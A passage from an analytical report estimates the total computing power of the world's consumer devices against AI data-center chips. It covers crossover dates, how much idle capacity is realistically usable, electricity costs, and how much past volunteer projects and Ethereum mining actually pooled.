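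The world's consumer hardware compares well with that of any single AI developer. Game consoles, at about 2.7 million H100e, had more theoretical 8-bit throughput than the hardware OpenAI used. But OpenAI's capacity quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and at that pace it would pass all consoles and private cars combined (4.6 million H100e) around September 2026.

### Ordinary servers

Epoch counts only dedicated AI chips, but data centers also hold the ordinary servers that run websites, databases and company software. Their capacity takes some guesswork. Manufacturers ship very roughly 13 million servers a year, so about 80 million are in use if each lasts six years. Suppose the average server has 48 processor cores running at 2.5 GHz, and each core does 32 operations per clock tick in 32-bit:

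80 million × 48 × 2.5 billion × 32 ≈ 0.3 × 10^21 FLOP/s

Many server chips do 64 operations per tick, which would double this estimate. They can do up to four times as many operations with 8-bit numbers, so the total is 0.6 to 1.2 million H100e. Intel's server processors since 2023 also have AI circuits that do 2,048 8-bit operations per core per tick. Ten million servers, each with 64 such cores running at 2 GHz, would add 1.3 million H100e.

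Ordinary servers therefore add perhaps 0.6 to 2.5 million H100e, which is little next to 20 million H100e of AI chips.

### The consumer fleet in 8-bit

The phone and PC totals so far are in 16-bit, apart from the separate line for NPUs, so they need converting to H100e. Under Epoch's rule of taking a chip's highest rating, a phone with an NPU counts at its NPU's speed, and an older phone at the 16-bit speed of its GPU. With the same phone tiers as before, in billions of phones times trillions of operations per second:

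1.2 × 15 + 1.2 × 3 + 2.6 × 0.3 ≈ 22.4

22.4 × 10^21 ÷ 1,979 × 10^12 ≈ 11.3 million H100e

Tablets and PCs without a graphics card are counted the same way. About 400 million of them have an NPU and are counted at its speed, and the rest are counted at the speed of their built-in GPU.

Graphics cards gain a lot from the switch to 8-bit. The RTX 4060's speed rises fourfold, to 121 trillion operations per second, whereas the H100's only doubles. Multiplying the central average of 40 trillion by four gives 160 trillion:

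0.15 × 160 + 0.10 × 5 = 24.5

24.5 × 10^21 ÷ 1,979 × 10^12 ≈ 12.4 million H100e

The low case uses 60 trillion operations per second for each graphics card with AI circuits, which is half the RTX 4060's rate. The high case uses 240 trillion, about the rate of the faster RTX 4070.

### Side by side

The device figures are for about the end of 2025, although the console sales run to September 2026. The range for AI chips is a factor of 1.5 in either direction, like Epoch's intervals for single chips. That is probably too wide for a total, because errors for different chips should partly cancel out.

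| | 16-bit, 10^21 FLOP/s | 8-bit, million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Phones | 5.0 (2.3 to 11.2) | 11.3 (3.6 to 30.6) |
| Tablets, and PCs without a graphics card | 1.8 (0.7 to 5.8) | 3.1 (0.9 to 9.7) |
| PCs with discrete graphics | 6.5 (1.7 to 16.4) | 12.4 (3.1 to 27.2) |
| Game consoles | 2.9 (2.2 to 3.7) | 2.7 (1.7 to 3.9) |
| Vehicles | not counted | 1.9 (0.8 to 3.4) |
| **Consumer fleet** | **16.2 (6.7 to 37.1)** | **31 (10 to 75)** |
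| AI chips operating, end of 2025 | 16 (11 to 24) | 16 (11 to 24) |
| AI chips sold, end of 2025 | 20 (13 to 30) | 20 (13 to 30) |
| AI chips sold, September 2026 (extrapolated) | 44 (29 to 65) | 44 (29 to 66) |
| Ordinary servers | 1 (0.3 to 2) | 1.5 (0.6 to 2.5) |

(The fleet's totals add up unrounded figures, which is why the low 16-bit cases come to 6.7 and not 6.9. The AI chip figures look the same in both columns because an H100 does 0.989 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit, so a million H100s come to almost exactly 10^21.)

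At the end of 2025, consumer devices and AI chips had about the same total 16-bit throughput. Consumer devices had 16.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, compared with 16 × 10^21 for the AI chips in operation and 20 × 10^21 for those sold. By September 2026, consumer devices would have had less than half the throughput of the AI chips sold, even if their total had grown by a quarter since the end of 2025.

At 8-bit precision, consumer devices had more computing power than data centers at the end of 2025, with 31 million H100e against 16 to 20 million. That lead depends on the NPU ratings. If NPUs deliver half their advertised performance, the consumer total drops to about 25 million H100e. If software can't use NPUs at all and phones run at GPU speed, it drops to about 20 million, the same as the AI chips sold. Even with full NPU ratings, by September 2026 the consumer total would have been slightly below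 that of the chips sold and perhaps still slightly above that of the chips in operation.

Consumer devices have far more computing power than data centers in plain 32-bit arithmetic. At 67 trillion FLOP/s each, 16 million H100s would do about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s, and the PlayStation 5s in use nearly match that with 0.9 × 10^21. All consumer devices together do very roughly half their 16-bit total in 32-bit, or 8 × 10^21. The H100 figure overstates the data centers' total, because a B200 counts as 2.5 H100e but is only slightly faster than an H100 in 32-bit. The difference would matter to few AI developers, since they use lower precision.

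These are all peak figures. Epoch AI considers H100e conversions most accurate for training, which is usually limited by arithmetic speed rather than memory.

### When the lines crossed

AI chip capacity has been growing much faster than the consumer fleet. Epoch AI fitted a trend to the capacity sold each quarter since 2022 and found growth of 3.3 times per year, with a 90 percent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. A newer figure of 2.5 times per year covers only the period since 2024, so it leaves out 2023, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold.

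For consumer devices, the best available series is Shen and colleagues' phone data. Their totals for 2020 and 2024, in exaFLOP/s, give this growth rate:

(2,758 ÷ 817)^(1/4) ≈ 1.36 times per year

The average phone speeds in the paper's text, 0.48 and 1.38 trillion FLOP/s, correspond to growth by a factor of 1.30 per year. Real growth may have been slower, because the figures for later years rely more on flagship chips. Assuming the whole fleet's computing power grows by a factor of 1.35 per year, the ratio of AI chips' computing power to the fleet's grows by a factor of 3.3 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 2.4 per year on the long trend for AI chips, or 1.9 on the newer one.

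At 16-bit precision, the total computing power of AI chips sold overtook that of consumer devices around August 2025. Projecting the consumer fleet backwards at a growth rate of 1.35 times per year gives the equivalent of 14.1 million H100s at the end of June 2025 and 15.2 million at the end of September. The AI chips sold by those dates were equivalent to 12.6 million and 16.5 million H100s. If only chips in operation count, the crossover came around the end of the year. Slower growth of the consumer fleet, such as 1.2 times per year, would hardly change the date.

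For 8-bit, the fleet was ahead by a factor of about 1.57 at the end of 2025 (31.4 ÷ 20). The time until the crossing is:

log 1.57 ÷ log 2.4 ≈ 0.5 years on the long trend

log 1.57 ÷ log 1.9 ≈ 0.7 years on the newer trend

Data centers would overtake consumer devices in 8-bit capacity in the third quarter of 2026, or a few months later if only chips in operation are counted. NPU ratings have risen faster than GPU speeds, so the consumer fleet's 8-bit capacity may be growing faster than 1.35 times per year. At 1.5 times per year, data centers would overtake it in about November 2026.

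The device estimates are less certain than the growth rates, so the range of possible dates is wide. These dates are for AI chips sold, using the actual sales up to September 2025 and the newer trend after that:

| Number format | Low case for devices | Central | High case for devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | summer 2024 | August 2025 | around the end of 2026 |
| 8-bit | early 2025 | third quarter of 2026 | early 2028 |

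The low and high cases differ by a factor of five or more, but this moves the date when AI chips overtake consumer devices by only two or three years. AI chips should therefore pull ahead before long if their growth continues, even if the central estimates here are far too low. In 32-bit arithmetic, they are probably some years from overtaking consumer devices and may never do so, because chipmakers now put most of their effort into lower precision.

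### A small share of the chips

AI chips reached this capacity while making up a tiny share of the world's processors. Epoch AI's table has about 870,000 AI chips sold in 2022. Phone makers shipped around 1.2 billion phones that year, each with its own main processor:

870,000 ÷ 1.2 billion ≈ 0.07 percent

The table has no data for AMD, Amazon or Huawei before 2024, so the true share was somewhat higher. Many cheap phones also have processors made with older technology. Counting only half of the phones as having advanced chips doubles the share, but only to 0.14 percent. By the third quarter of 2025, AI chip sales had grown to about 2.7 million per quarter, or 0.9 percent of the number of phones.

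AI chips are much larger and faster than phone processors. A B200 contains two pieces of silicon of about 800 square millimeters each, while a flagship phone's processor has about 100 square millimeters. AI chips therefore make up a much larger share of the silicon than of the number of chips. The average AI chip sold in that quarter had 1.4 H100e of computing power, while the average phone in use has about 0.0023 H100e by the central estimate, so one of these AI chips equals roughly 600 phones.

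This concentration is part of why some researchers consider AI chips practical to regulate. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can detect large-scale AI work because it often needs thousands of specialized chips in large data centers that use a lot of power. The paper uses "AI chips" to mean only high-end data-center chips, and it recommends excluding small-scale computing from any controls. On the central 8-bit estimate for the end of 2025, such controls would have covered less than half of the world's theoretical throughput, but in far fewer places.

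## How much of the capacity sits idle

The totals so far assume that every device runs at full speed around the clock. A laptop used for two hours of email and browsing a day is unused for the other 22, and its processor is mostly idle even during those two hours. This idle time is potentially a large reserve of computing power, but an outside project can't use the 22 hours if the laptop's lid is closed.

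"Idle capacity" can mean the time when nobody is using a device, the part of the processor left over while somebody is, or the capacity an outsider could use without the owner minding. Only the last of these is available for outside work, and it is the hardest to measure.

### Hours of use

People use their phones for about four hours a day. Backlinko's *Smartphone Usage Statistics*, a marketing company's page, gives a worldwide average of 3 hours 45 minutes online. It also gives 5 hours 16 minutes for late 2025, an hour and a half more than one quarter earlier, but somebody probably copied that number into the wrong table, because the page lists the same one for American adults. Elite Content Marketer, a similar compilation, cites a 2026 survey in which American adults reported 4 hours 5 minutes a day on phones, 2 hours 7 minutes on laptops, 1 hour 41 minutes on desktops and 1 hour 16 minutes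 on tablets. Self-reported hours are unreliable, but an error of an hour hardly matters here because phones are unused for about 20 hours a day.

Much of that time comes in pieces too short to be useful. Americans check their phones about 186 times a day, according to Electronics360's *How often do you check your smartphone?* (2025). Over 16 waking hours, that is about one check every five minutes.

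Daily hours of PC use have changed surprisingly little. Naik cites an estimate by Hilbert and López that PCs use 6 to 9 percent of their installed capacity. This equals 1.4 to 2.2 hours a day, so it looks more like time at the keyboard than processor load. The hours in the American survey work out to 9 percent of the day for laptops and 7 percent for desktops.

Naik also lists Hilbert and López's shares of capacity and of actual computing in 2007. PCs had 66 percent of the capacity and did 52 percent of the computing, while servers had 3 percent of the capacity and did 11 percent of the computing:

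(11 ÷ 3) ÷ (52 ÷ 66) ≈ 4.7

Companies used their servers almost five times as heavily as people used their PCs. Game consoles had 25 percent of the capacity and did 20 percent of the computing, about the same ratio as for PCs. There seems to be no good recent public figure for daily console use, so one and a half to two hours is still a reasonable guess.

### The eight-hour figure

Xue and colleagues write in their paper on idle computing that phones and laptops are idle for an average of 8 hours a day. They cite a Backlinko page whose January 2026 version has figures on phone use but none on idle time. Subtracting 3 hours 45 minutes of use from 24 hours leaves about 20 idle hours, not 8. In their other paper, they cite the same page for 3 to 6 hours of use a day and say that phones are idle at least 75 percent of the time, or 18 hours a day.

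The second paper assumes that a device could do outside work for 8 hours a day while charging, a figure that probably comes from overnight charging. One of its sources for this assumption is *Computing While Charging* by Arslan, Singh and colleagues (2012), who built a system that gives computing jobs to charging phones and tested it on 18 phones. *A Volunteered Computing Platform*, a set of slides, summarizes the charging habits found in that project. Phones charged for about 30 minutes at a time by day and 7 hours at night. They transferred less than 2 megabytes of data while charging at night, so their owners were probably asleep.

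Eight hours is therefore a slightly high estimate of how long a phone spends on the charger overnight. It is much too low an estimate of idle time, and it barely applies to laptops.

Real apps can use only part of the night. The phone version of BOINC, free software for donating computing power to science, waits until the battery is more than 95 percent charged (Belic 2013, *An app uses your smartphone's idle time to work for science*). Phones typically take just under two hours to charge, which leaves about five hours. Samsung's Power Sleep app worked only if the phone was plugged in and on Wi-Fi with its alarm set, according to CTV News. These conditions keep the owner from noticing the app, but they also rule out most of the day. Five hours is 21 percent of the day, and some owners charge at other times or have no Wi-Fi. A program that starts before the battery is full could make up some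 of that loss, so 20 percent is a fair central estimate for a phone's availability, with a range of 10 to 33 percent.

### PCs whose owners volunteered

For PCs, the best measurements come from SETI@home, a project that used volunteers' computers to search radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life. Anderson and Fedak, in *The Computational and Storage Potential of Volunteer Computing*, analyzed 331,785 computers that were doing its work in February 2006. BOINC was running 81 percent of the time, which is roughly how long the computers were on. The owners' settings allowed it to compute for 84 percent of that time, and SETI@home's program then got 90 percent of the processor:

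0.81 × 0.84 × 0.90 ≈ 0.61

The 90 percent figure also roughly measures how much of a processor is free while its owner is using the computer, since 72 percent of users let BOINC run then. But it covers only the CPU. Someone playing a game needs the graphics card, which has most of a gaming PC's computing power.

Anderson and Fedak's own result, 0.28, is lower than availability alone because they also subtract the time volunteers give to other projects. They then halve the result because many projects send each job to two volunteers to catch wrong answers. They don't subtract time without an internet connection, because SETI@home's computers can keep working between downloads. The computers were connected for 83 percent of the time they were on, so availability for a job that needs a constant connection would be about 0.51 instead of 0.61.

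Later studies give similar figures. *On Correlated Availability in Internet-Distributed Systems* (Kondo, Andrzejak and Anderson, 2008) recorded when BOINC could use the processors of 112,268 computers, 81 percent of them in homes, and found that they were available 62 percent of the time on average. *The Limits of Volunteer Computing* (Anderson, 2011) gives 65 percent for 800,000 computers.

All three figures describe people who chose to install BOINC, and many of them presumably left their computers on for it. Most PCs now go to sleep automatically when idle. If an outside program could run only while the PC was on anyway, it would get about two hours a day, or 8 percent. The volunteers' 60 percent is better read as an upper limit for PCs in general. Between the two, 25 percent seems reasonable for PCs with a graphics card and 15 percent for the others, more of which are laptops that stay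 closed during the day. These percentages are judgments, and a survey of how long ordinary PCs stay awake would be more useful than any of the volunteer data.

Average availability also hides large differences between machines. In the study by Kondo and colleagues, more than 40 percent of the computers were available at least 80 percent of the time, while the rest were spread almost evenly between 0 and 80 percent. Javadi, Kondo and colleagues studied about 230,000 SETI@home computers and found that availability often follows different statistical patterns on different machines. Availability also varies with the time of day. Phones are most available between 9 pm and 6 am, but computer availability in western and central Europe was about 20 percent below its maximum during those hours, perhaps because people turned their PCs off at night.

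Uninterrupted stretches of availability lasted 20 hours on average, with a median of 8. Office computers were available for more of the time than home computers, but in stretches only about a fifth as long. In their paper on idle computing, Xue and colleagues assume that 1 percent of devices drop out per hour and call this conservative. That looks optimistic, because a mean stretch of 20 hours corresponds to about 5 percent per hour, even for desktop and laptop computers whose owners wanted to help.

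### What else the owner would mind

Arslan and colleagues' measurements show that running a phone hard while it charges slows the charging. The heavy use also heats the battery, and heat combined with a full charge ages it faster. Replacing the battery costs far more than the electricity for a year of this use. Laptops have the same problem, and running them with the lid closed can make them even hotter.

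A device with a bad connection can reduce the total output of a group. Arslan and colleagues gave a queue of files to six phones with identical processors, then removed the two with the slowest connections and repeated the test. The remaining four made up for the missing two because files no longer got stuck on slow connections.

The device count leaves out phones that lie unused in drawers. *Junkyard Computing* (Switzer, Marcano and colleagues, 2023) reports that 1.5 billion smartphones are sold each year and that most leave service within two years, with the majority then ending up in drawers and storage units. Two years is shorter than the average of about four years in the phone count here, perhaps because some phones find a second owner. The paper also shows that even ten-year-old phones can do some of the work of cloud servers. The unused phones would have to be collected first, and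 they would then form a small data center rather than part of the consumer fleet.

### How far below peak

Software and heat keep even an available device from sustaining its peak throughput. Xue and colleagues discuss the slowdown from heat but don't quantify it. In the 20-minute stress test of 3DMark, a popular graphics benchmark, flagship phones often finish at 50–80% of their starting speed.

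Their training test from the device count is more useful, because it combines both effects. The phone sustained about 5 percent of its 16-bit peak, and since its run lasted almost an hour, it had time to get hot. The laptop did better. Its M2 Pro has a graphics processor with a peak of about 6.8 trillion FLOP/s, so:

1.3 ÷ 6.8 ≈ 19 percent

The laptop finished in eight minutes, so heat may not have slowed it much. The NVIDIA card reached 2 percent mostly because the model was small. Graphics cards can sustain 30 to 50 percent on larger jobs with well-tuned software.

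Data-center chips also run well below peak. Meta reported using 38 to 43 percent of peak in a carefully optimized run, training the largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s. Inference often uses a smaller share because the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Discounting consumer devices for running below peak, but not AI chips, therefore understates the consumer devices' relative computing power by a factor of two or more.

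The central estimates here are 15 percent of peak for phones and tablets, 20 percent for PCs without a graphics card, and 30 percent for consoles and PCs with a graphics card. The phone estimate is three times the measured figure, to allow for better software. Consoles have cooling designed for hours of gaming, but nobody seems to have tuned AI training software for them.

### The electricity bill

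The consumer fleet would draw about 150 GW at full load by the earlier estimate, five times the 30 GW for all AI chips sold by the end of 2025. PCs with a graphics card account for about 63 GW of this, phones and tablets for 41, consoles for 24 and other PCs for 20. Varying the assumed wattages gives a range:

| Class | Watts per device: low, central, high | Total, GW |
|---|---|---|
| Phones and tablets | 4, 7, 10 | 23 to 58 |
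| PCs without a graphics card | 20, 30, 60 | 13 to 39 |
| PCs with discrete graphics | 150, 250, 400 | 38 to 100 |
| Large consoles | 150, 200, 220 | 18 to 26 |
| **Total** | | **92 to 223** |

Even the low total is three times the figure for AI chips. The central estimate of 150 GW would be roughly 4 percent of the world's average electricity use, which is about 3,500 GW. Naik called the energy cost of running every computer at full load prohibitive. That seems too strong for the world's power supply, although the electricity would cost about $220 billion a year at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, a typical household price.

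Owners care about the cost of running their own device. A phone drawing 10 watts for seven hours every night uses about 26 kWh a year, which costs $4.30, too little for most owners to notice. The charger adds to this, since only 58 to 87 percent of the power from the socket reaches the phone. A gaming PC drawing 250 watts for eight hours a day uses 730 kWh a year and costs about $124, which most owners would notice.

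Whether consumer devices use less electricity than data centers for the same work is disputed. Xue and colleagues find that they do. In their test, the phone used 9.75 watt-hours, the laptop used 2, and the graphics card, which represented the cloud, used 15.28. But the card ran at 2 percent of its peak, so it poorly represents a data center that runs its chips at 40 percent.

Scaling each result up to 10^21 FLOP makes the comparison fairer. The data center figure is for an H100 assumed to run at 40 percent of its 16-bit peak and draw 1,750 watts, which is the chip's 700 watts times 2.5 to cover servers, cooling and other overhead. Data centers pay perhaps 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

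| Machine | Electricity for 10^21 FLOP | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Phone (Snapdragon 888) | 16 MWh | $2,700 |
| Laptop (M2 Pro) | 3.3 MWh | $550 |
| Graphics card (A5000) at home, small job | 25 MWh | $4,200 |
| Gaming PC at 12 trillion FLOP/s and 250 W (assumed) | 5.8 MWh | $980 |
| H100 in a data center (assumed) | 1.2 MWh | $100 |

The laptop comes closest to the H100, but its owner still pays five to six times as much for electricity. The true ratio may be higher, because the 15 watts measured for the laptop is low for a machine of that class under full load. The phone's owner pays 27 times as much as the H100's operator. Better software would reduce this, but the phone would have to become 13 times as efficient just to match the H100's electricity use, and households also pay a higher price for electricity.

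The comparison is worse for phones if buyers pay owners more than the cost of their electricity. A message in the mailing-list thread *Is Crowd Computing the Next Big Thing?* (2019) quotes the company Neocortix as offering up to $80 a year for a phone that computes for 8 hours a day, or 2.7 cents an hour. At the speed of Xue and colleagues' phone, about 2,300 phones would match one H100 running at 40 percent of peak. Renting them at that rate would cost about $60 an hour, while an H100 rents for a few dollars an hour. The $80 was a maximum, but phones would have to rent for much less to be attractive for ordinary computing jobs.

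### Usable capacity

The discounts combine into one formula:

usable capacity = peak × availability × sustained share

Multiplying these averages assumes that fast devices are about as available as slow ones. This assumption holds reasonably well for volunteers' PCs, since Kondo and colleagues found little correlation between speed and availability.

For phones, the central case is 5.0 × 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.15, in units of 10^21 FLOP/s. The table shows the same calculation for each device class. It uses only the central 16-bit peaks from the device counts, so its ranges reflect only the uncertainty about availability and sustained speed.

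| Class | Peak, 10^21 FLOP/s | Availability | Sustained share | Usable, 10^21 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 5.0 | 0.20 (0.10 to 0.33) | 0.15 (0.05 to 0.30) | 0.15 (0.03 to 0.50) |
| Tablets | 0.8 | 0.15 (0.05 to 0.33) | 0.15 (0.05 to 0.30) | 0.02 (0.002 to 0.08) |
| PCs without a graphics card | 1.0 | 0.15 (0.08 to 0.60) | 0.20 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.24) |
| PCs with discrete graphics | 6.5 | 0.25 (0.08 to 0.60) | 0.30 (0.05 to 0.50) | 0.49 (0.03 to 1.95) |
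| Game consoles | 2.9 | 0.15 (0.05 to 0.33) | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) | 0.13 (0.01 to 0.48) |
| **Consumer fleet** | **16.2** | | | **0.8 (0.08 to 3.2)** |
| Vehicles, in 8-bit operations (do not add) | 3.8 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) | 0.34 (0.04 to 0.95) |
| AI chips operating, end of 2025 | 16 | 0.80 (0.60 to 0.95) | 0.40 (0.20 to 0.50) | 5.1 (1.9 to 7.6) |

About 5 percent of the fleet's peak is usable in the central case, with a range of 0.5 to 20 percent. This assumes that every owner takes part, which has never come close to happening. Using the consoles and vehicles would also require permission from their manufacturers, who control what software runs on them.

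PCs with a graphics card have 40 percent of the fleet's peak capacity but 60 percent of its usable capacity, because they can run longer than phones and closer to their full speed. If their availability were 60 percent, as it was for the volunteers, the fleet's usable total would rise from 0.8 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Changing any other central value for availability would have much less effect.

At the end of 2025, consumer devices and operating AI chips had almost the same 16-bit peak. After the discounts, the AI chips have about six times as much usable capacity. The ranges overlap, so consumer devices could still be ahead, but only under optimistic assumptions for them and pessimistic ones for data centers. In 8-bit, the same central discounts reduce consumer devices from 31 million H100e to about 1.6 million, compared with about 5 million for the AI chips. The 8-bit estimate for consumer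 devices is less certain because it applies the sustained shares of graphics processors to NPUs.

At these availabilities, the phones, tablets, PCs and consoles would draw about 30 GW on average, compared with about 19 GW for the AI chips in use. The consumer devices would need roughly ten times as much electricity per operation as the AI chips.

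## How much has been pooled in practice

Most past projects obtained far less than the 5 percent of the consumer fleet's peak throughput that would be usable if every owner took part. The best volunteer project obtained about 0.04 percent, a share called the harvested fraction. Ethereum mining, which paid owners, used about 7 percent, but mostly on machines built for mining.

Calculating each fraction requires the fleet's total computing power in the same year. In 32-bit arithmetic, which suits most of these projects, the fleet's peak was very roughly 8 × 10^21 FLOP/s at the end of 2025. Dividing by 1.35 for each year before that gives 1.0 × 10^21 at the end of 2018, 1.4 × 10^21 in April 2020 and 2.7 × 10^21 in May 2022. These totals could be off by a factor of two or three, but the fractions differ from one another by much more than that.

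### SETI@home and BOINC

SETI@home began in 1999 and soon had around a million volunteers. *HEP@Home*, a paper on a similar system for physics, puts it at about 1 million computers and 60 trillion FLOP/s in the mid-2000s. Anderson and Fedak measured a sustained 95.5 trillion FLOP/s from their 331,785 computers in 2006. Hilbert and López's inventory implies about 4 × 10^18 instructions per second for the world's general-purpose computers that year, so if one instruction counts as one FLOP:

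95.5 × 10^12 ÷ 4 × 10^18 ≈ 0.002 percent

SETI@home's share of the machines was higher, at about 0.04 percent of roughly 900 million PCs. The measured speed already reflects the losses from machines being off, working on other projects and running duplicate jobs.

The number of registered computers is a poor guide to the number that are active. *Astrophysics in 2006* (2007), a yearly review of the field, reports just under 600,000 participants and more than 1.3 million computers for February 2007. That is four times the number of active computers Anderson and Fedak found a year earlier, and it probably includes many that were no longer active. The review also mentions a single volunteer who supplied 74 billion FLOP/s, about as much as 260 average computers in the 2006 measurement.

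By December 2018, graphics cards were doing most of the computing. *BOINC* (Anderson, 2019) reports about 700,000 active devices with 560,000 GPUs across all volunteer projects, and an average throughput of 93 petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s). That is 0.01 percent of the peak computing power of the world's consumer devices. *Personal Volunteer Computing* (2018) gives a lower figure for BOINC alone, 22.6 petaFLOP/s from 858,000 computers, or 0.002 percent. It is unclear why the larger throughput comes from fewer devices.

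Some published figures for these projects are wrong. *Powershare Mechanics* (2019) lists one BOINC project, World Community Grid, at 792,885 teraFLOP/s in December 2018, more than eight times Anderson's total for all volunteer projects that month. The unit was presumably gigaFLOP/s, which would make the figure a thousand times smaller.

Anderson thought that volunteer computing could grow enormously. He multiplied 2 billion PCs by 3 trillion FLOP/s each, took from earlier studies that 5 to 10 percent of the people who hear of volunteer computing join and that PCs are available 60 percent of the time, and arrived at hundreds of exaFLOP/s once phones are included. For PCs alone, his lower participation rate gives:

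2 billion × 3 trillion × 0.05 × 0.60 = 180 × 10^18 FLOP/s

The projects were getting about one two-thousandth of that. The calculation assumes that every PC is as fast as a new one and, more seriously, that everybody has heard of volunteer computing. Press coverage faded after 2001, and the number of volunteers fell from about a million to 200,000. Intel, HTC and Samsung promoted their own versions of BOINC, but Anderson reports that none brought a significant lasting increase.

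BOINC can't run on iPhones because Apple's rules forbid apps to download new program code, which BOINC needs to do. Running it on consoles would require the manufacturers' permission. BOINC does run on Android, but in 2018 no project had a program that used the phone's GPU.

SETI@home stopped sending out work in March 2020. Other BOINC projects continue, and some publish their size. GPUGRID simulates molecules on graphics cards, and its *View breakdown by BOINC version* lists 1,390 active Windows computers and 364 running Linux in 2026.

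### Folding@home

Folding@home, which started in October 2000, simulates how proteins move by giving each volunteer's computer a small piece of a simulation to work on. *Folding@Home and Genome@Home* (2009) reports that more than 40,000 people contributed 10,000 CPU-years in about 12 months. That equals 10,000 processors running continuously, or about 0.002 percent of the 500 to 600 million PCs of the time.

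Sony then did what BOINC's developers could only hope for and put the program on its console. From March 2007 to November 2012, PlayStation 3 owners could run Folding@home, and within six months they had helped to push it past one petaFLOP/s. When Sony ended the program, it said that more than 15 million users had taken part and had donated over 100 million hours. It had sold about 70 million consoles by then, so perhaps one owner in five tried it. But they didn't stay long:

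100 million hours ÷ 15 million users ≈ 7 hours per user

100 million hours ÷ 49,000 hours in the whole period ≈ 2,000 consoles running at a time

On average, about 0.006 percent of the PlayStation 3s in people's homes were working for the project at any moment. Many more than 2,000 consoles were running in the first year, so very few must have been running in the later years.

The largest volunteer effort so far came during the pandemic. Folding@home turned to the coronavirus in early 2020 and grew from about 30,000 devices to over a million in less than three months, according to *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021). Strait (2020), writing for the university that hosted the project, put the number at over 4 million computers. That figure may be a count of processor cores, of which the project had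 between 4.6 and 4.8 million.

The usual figure for Folding@home's peak is 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, in April 2020. It comes from the project itself. Windows Central's *Folding@home coronavirus project is 15 times faster than any supercomputer* (2020) reports the project's claim of about 2.4 exaFLOP/s, "faster than the top 500 supercomputers combined". Zimmerman and colleagues, who ran the simulations, give 1.01 × 10^18 FLOP/s, less than half as much.

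Part of the gap comes from how long a device counts as active. The project's website counted every processor that had returned work in the last 50 days (AnandTech, 2020). Thousands of people joined and left every day, so this count included many processors whose owners had already quit. Zimmerman and colleagues counted only devices that took part during a three-day window and found about 280,000 GPUs, compared with the 435,563 shown on the website in late March.

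Both totals are also in "x86" FLOP/s, after the type of processor in most PCs. A graphics card can do some operations in one step that take such a processor several, and the x86 figure counts the several. In the operations the hardware actually did, Zimmerman and colleagues' assumptions give:

280,000 × 1.672 trillion + 4.8 million × 0.0127 trillion ≈ 0.53 × 10^18 FLOP/s

This is 0.04 percent of the fleet's peak in April 2020. The website's count, likewise converted, comes to about 1.2 × 10^18, or 0.08 percent. Zimmerman and colleagues call their assumptions conservative because a graphics card from 2014 can reach 5 trillion FLOP/s, but that is roughly the card's rated peak, and a third of it is reasonable for sustained work. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the 2.43 × 10^18 figure to gauge how much computing power volunteers might pool.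 The stricter figure is 4.6 times lower, and some of that computing power came from organizations rather than homes.

Then most of the volunteers left. In *Historical TFLOPS stats*, a thread from March 2025 on the project's forum, a participant finds less activity than in 2018, before the pandemic. Another puts the number of active users since the pandemic mostly at 8,000 to 12,000, where one finished job a week is enough to count as active. These are users and not devices, so they aren't quite comparable with the million of 2020, but the drop is clearly huge. A regular on the forum blames the electricity:

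> power bills started coming in and everyone just ran away

A moderator in another thread, *How many people are really contributing to F@H?*, estimates around 6,500 active users. Another poster there found that the output of a single RTX 4060, the mid-range gaming card from the device count, ranked around 850th among current donors.

### Ethereum mining

Until September 2022, people could earn the cryptocurrency Ethereum by having their hardware guess numbers correctly. Each correct guess added a block of transactions to the shared ledger. This was probably the largest pooling of consumer graphics cards ever, but nobody counted the cards, so their number has to be estimated from the network's total guessing speed, called the hash rate.

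The hash rate peaked at roughly 1,100 trillion guesses per second in May 2022. Among the common cards, AMD's RX 580 made about 30 million guesses per second and NVIDIA's RTX 3070 about 60 million. With 45 million as the average:

1,100 trillion ÷ 45 million ≈ 24 million cards

McDonald (2021), in *Ethereum Emissions*, allows a check through electricity. He estimates that the network drew 3.3 GW on 13 May 2022, including losses in the grid and in power supplies, cooling, and the other parts of each computer. His factors for these imply about 2.5 GW for the cards themselves, and the typical card in his benchmarks drew 109 watts:

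3.3 GW × 0.90 ÷ (1.03 × 1.10 × 1.06) ÷ 109 W ≈ 23 million cards

McDonald's low and high cases give 19 and 25 million cards. Their agreement with the other calculation is weaker evidence than it looks, because he also started from the hash rate. Both calculations ignore the specialized Ethereum machines that a few companies sold. About 20 million cards seems a fair estimate, with a range of 15 to 30 million.

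Nearly all of these were ordinary gaming models. NVIDIA did sell special mining cards, but McDonald works out that its reported sales of $526 million would account for only 28 trillion guesses per second, less than 3 percent of the peak. If gaming PCs held another 250 million cards in 2022, as in the central case for 2025, miners had about 7 percent of the world's total. At 10 trillion FLOP/s each, the mining cards also had about 7 percent of the fleet's 32-bit peak. (They did little of this arithmetic, since Ethereum's puzzle depended mostly on fast memory, so the 7 percent is the capacity that mining occupied.)

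Most of the cards weren't in gaming PCs, though. McDonald looked at about 70,000 active mining computers in one large pool, a group of miners who share their rewards. Computers slow enough to have a single card made up 31 percent of the total but supplied only 3 percent of the hash rate. The next group, probably with two to five cards each, supplied 22 percent. Faster machines, typically with six cards, supplied 74 percent, and few people would own one of these for any purpose other than mining.

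If that pool was typical, single-card PCs contributed only about 600,000 cards, roughly 0.2 percent of the cards in gaming PCs. That is twice the number of GPUs in Folding@home at its peak. Adding the middle group raises the total to 5 million cards, or 2 percent.

Ordinary PCs did a low share of the mining, even though it was very profitable at times. In May 2021 miners earned about $2.4 billion. At the hash rate McDonald cites for that month, 643 trillion hashes per second, an average card earned over $5 a day and used about 50 cents of electricity at a household price. Dedicated machines were more profitable than ordinary PCs because they used less electricity per card on overhead. In McDonald's worst case, a hobbyist's card draws 78 watts from the wall and the rest of the PC draws 100, so the PC uses 2.28 times as much electricity as the card alone. With eight large cards in one machine,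 the overhead is 1 percent. Single-card PCs were therefore the first to lose money when rewards fell.

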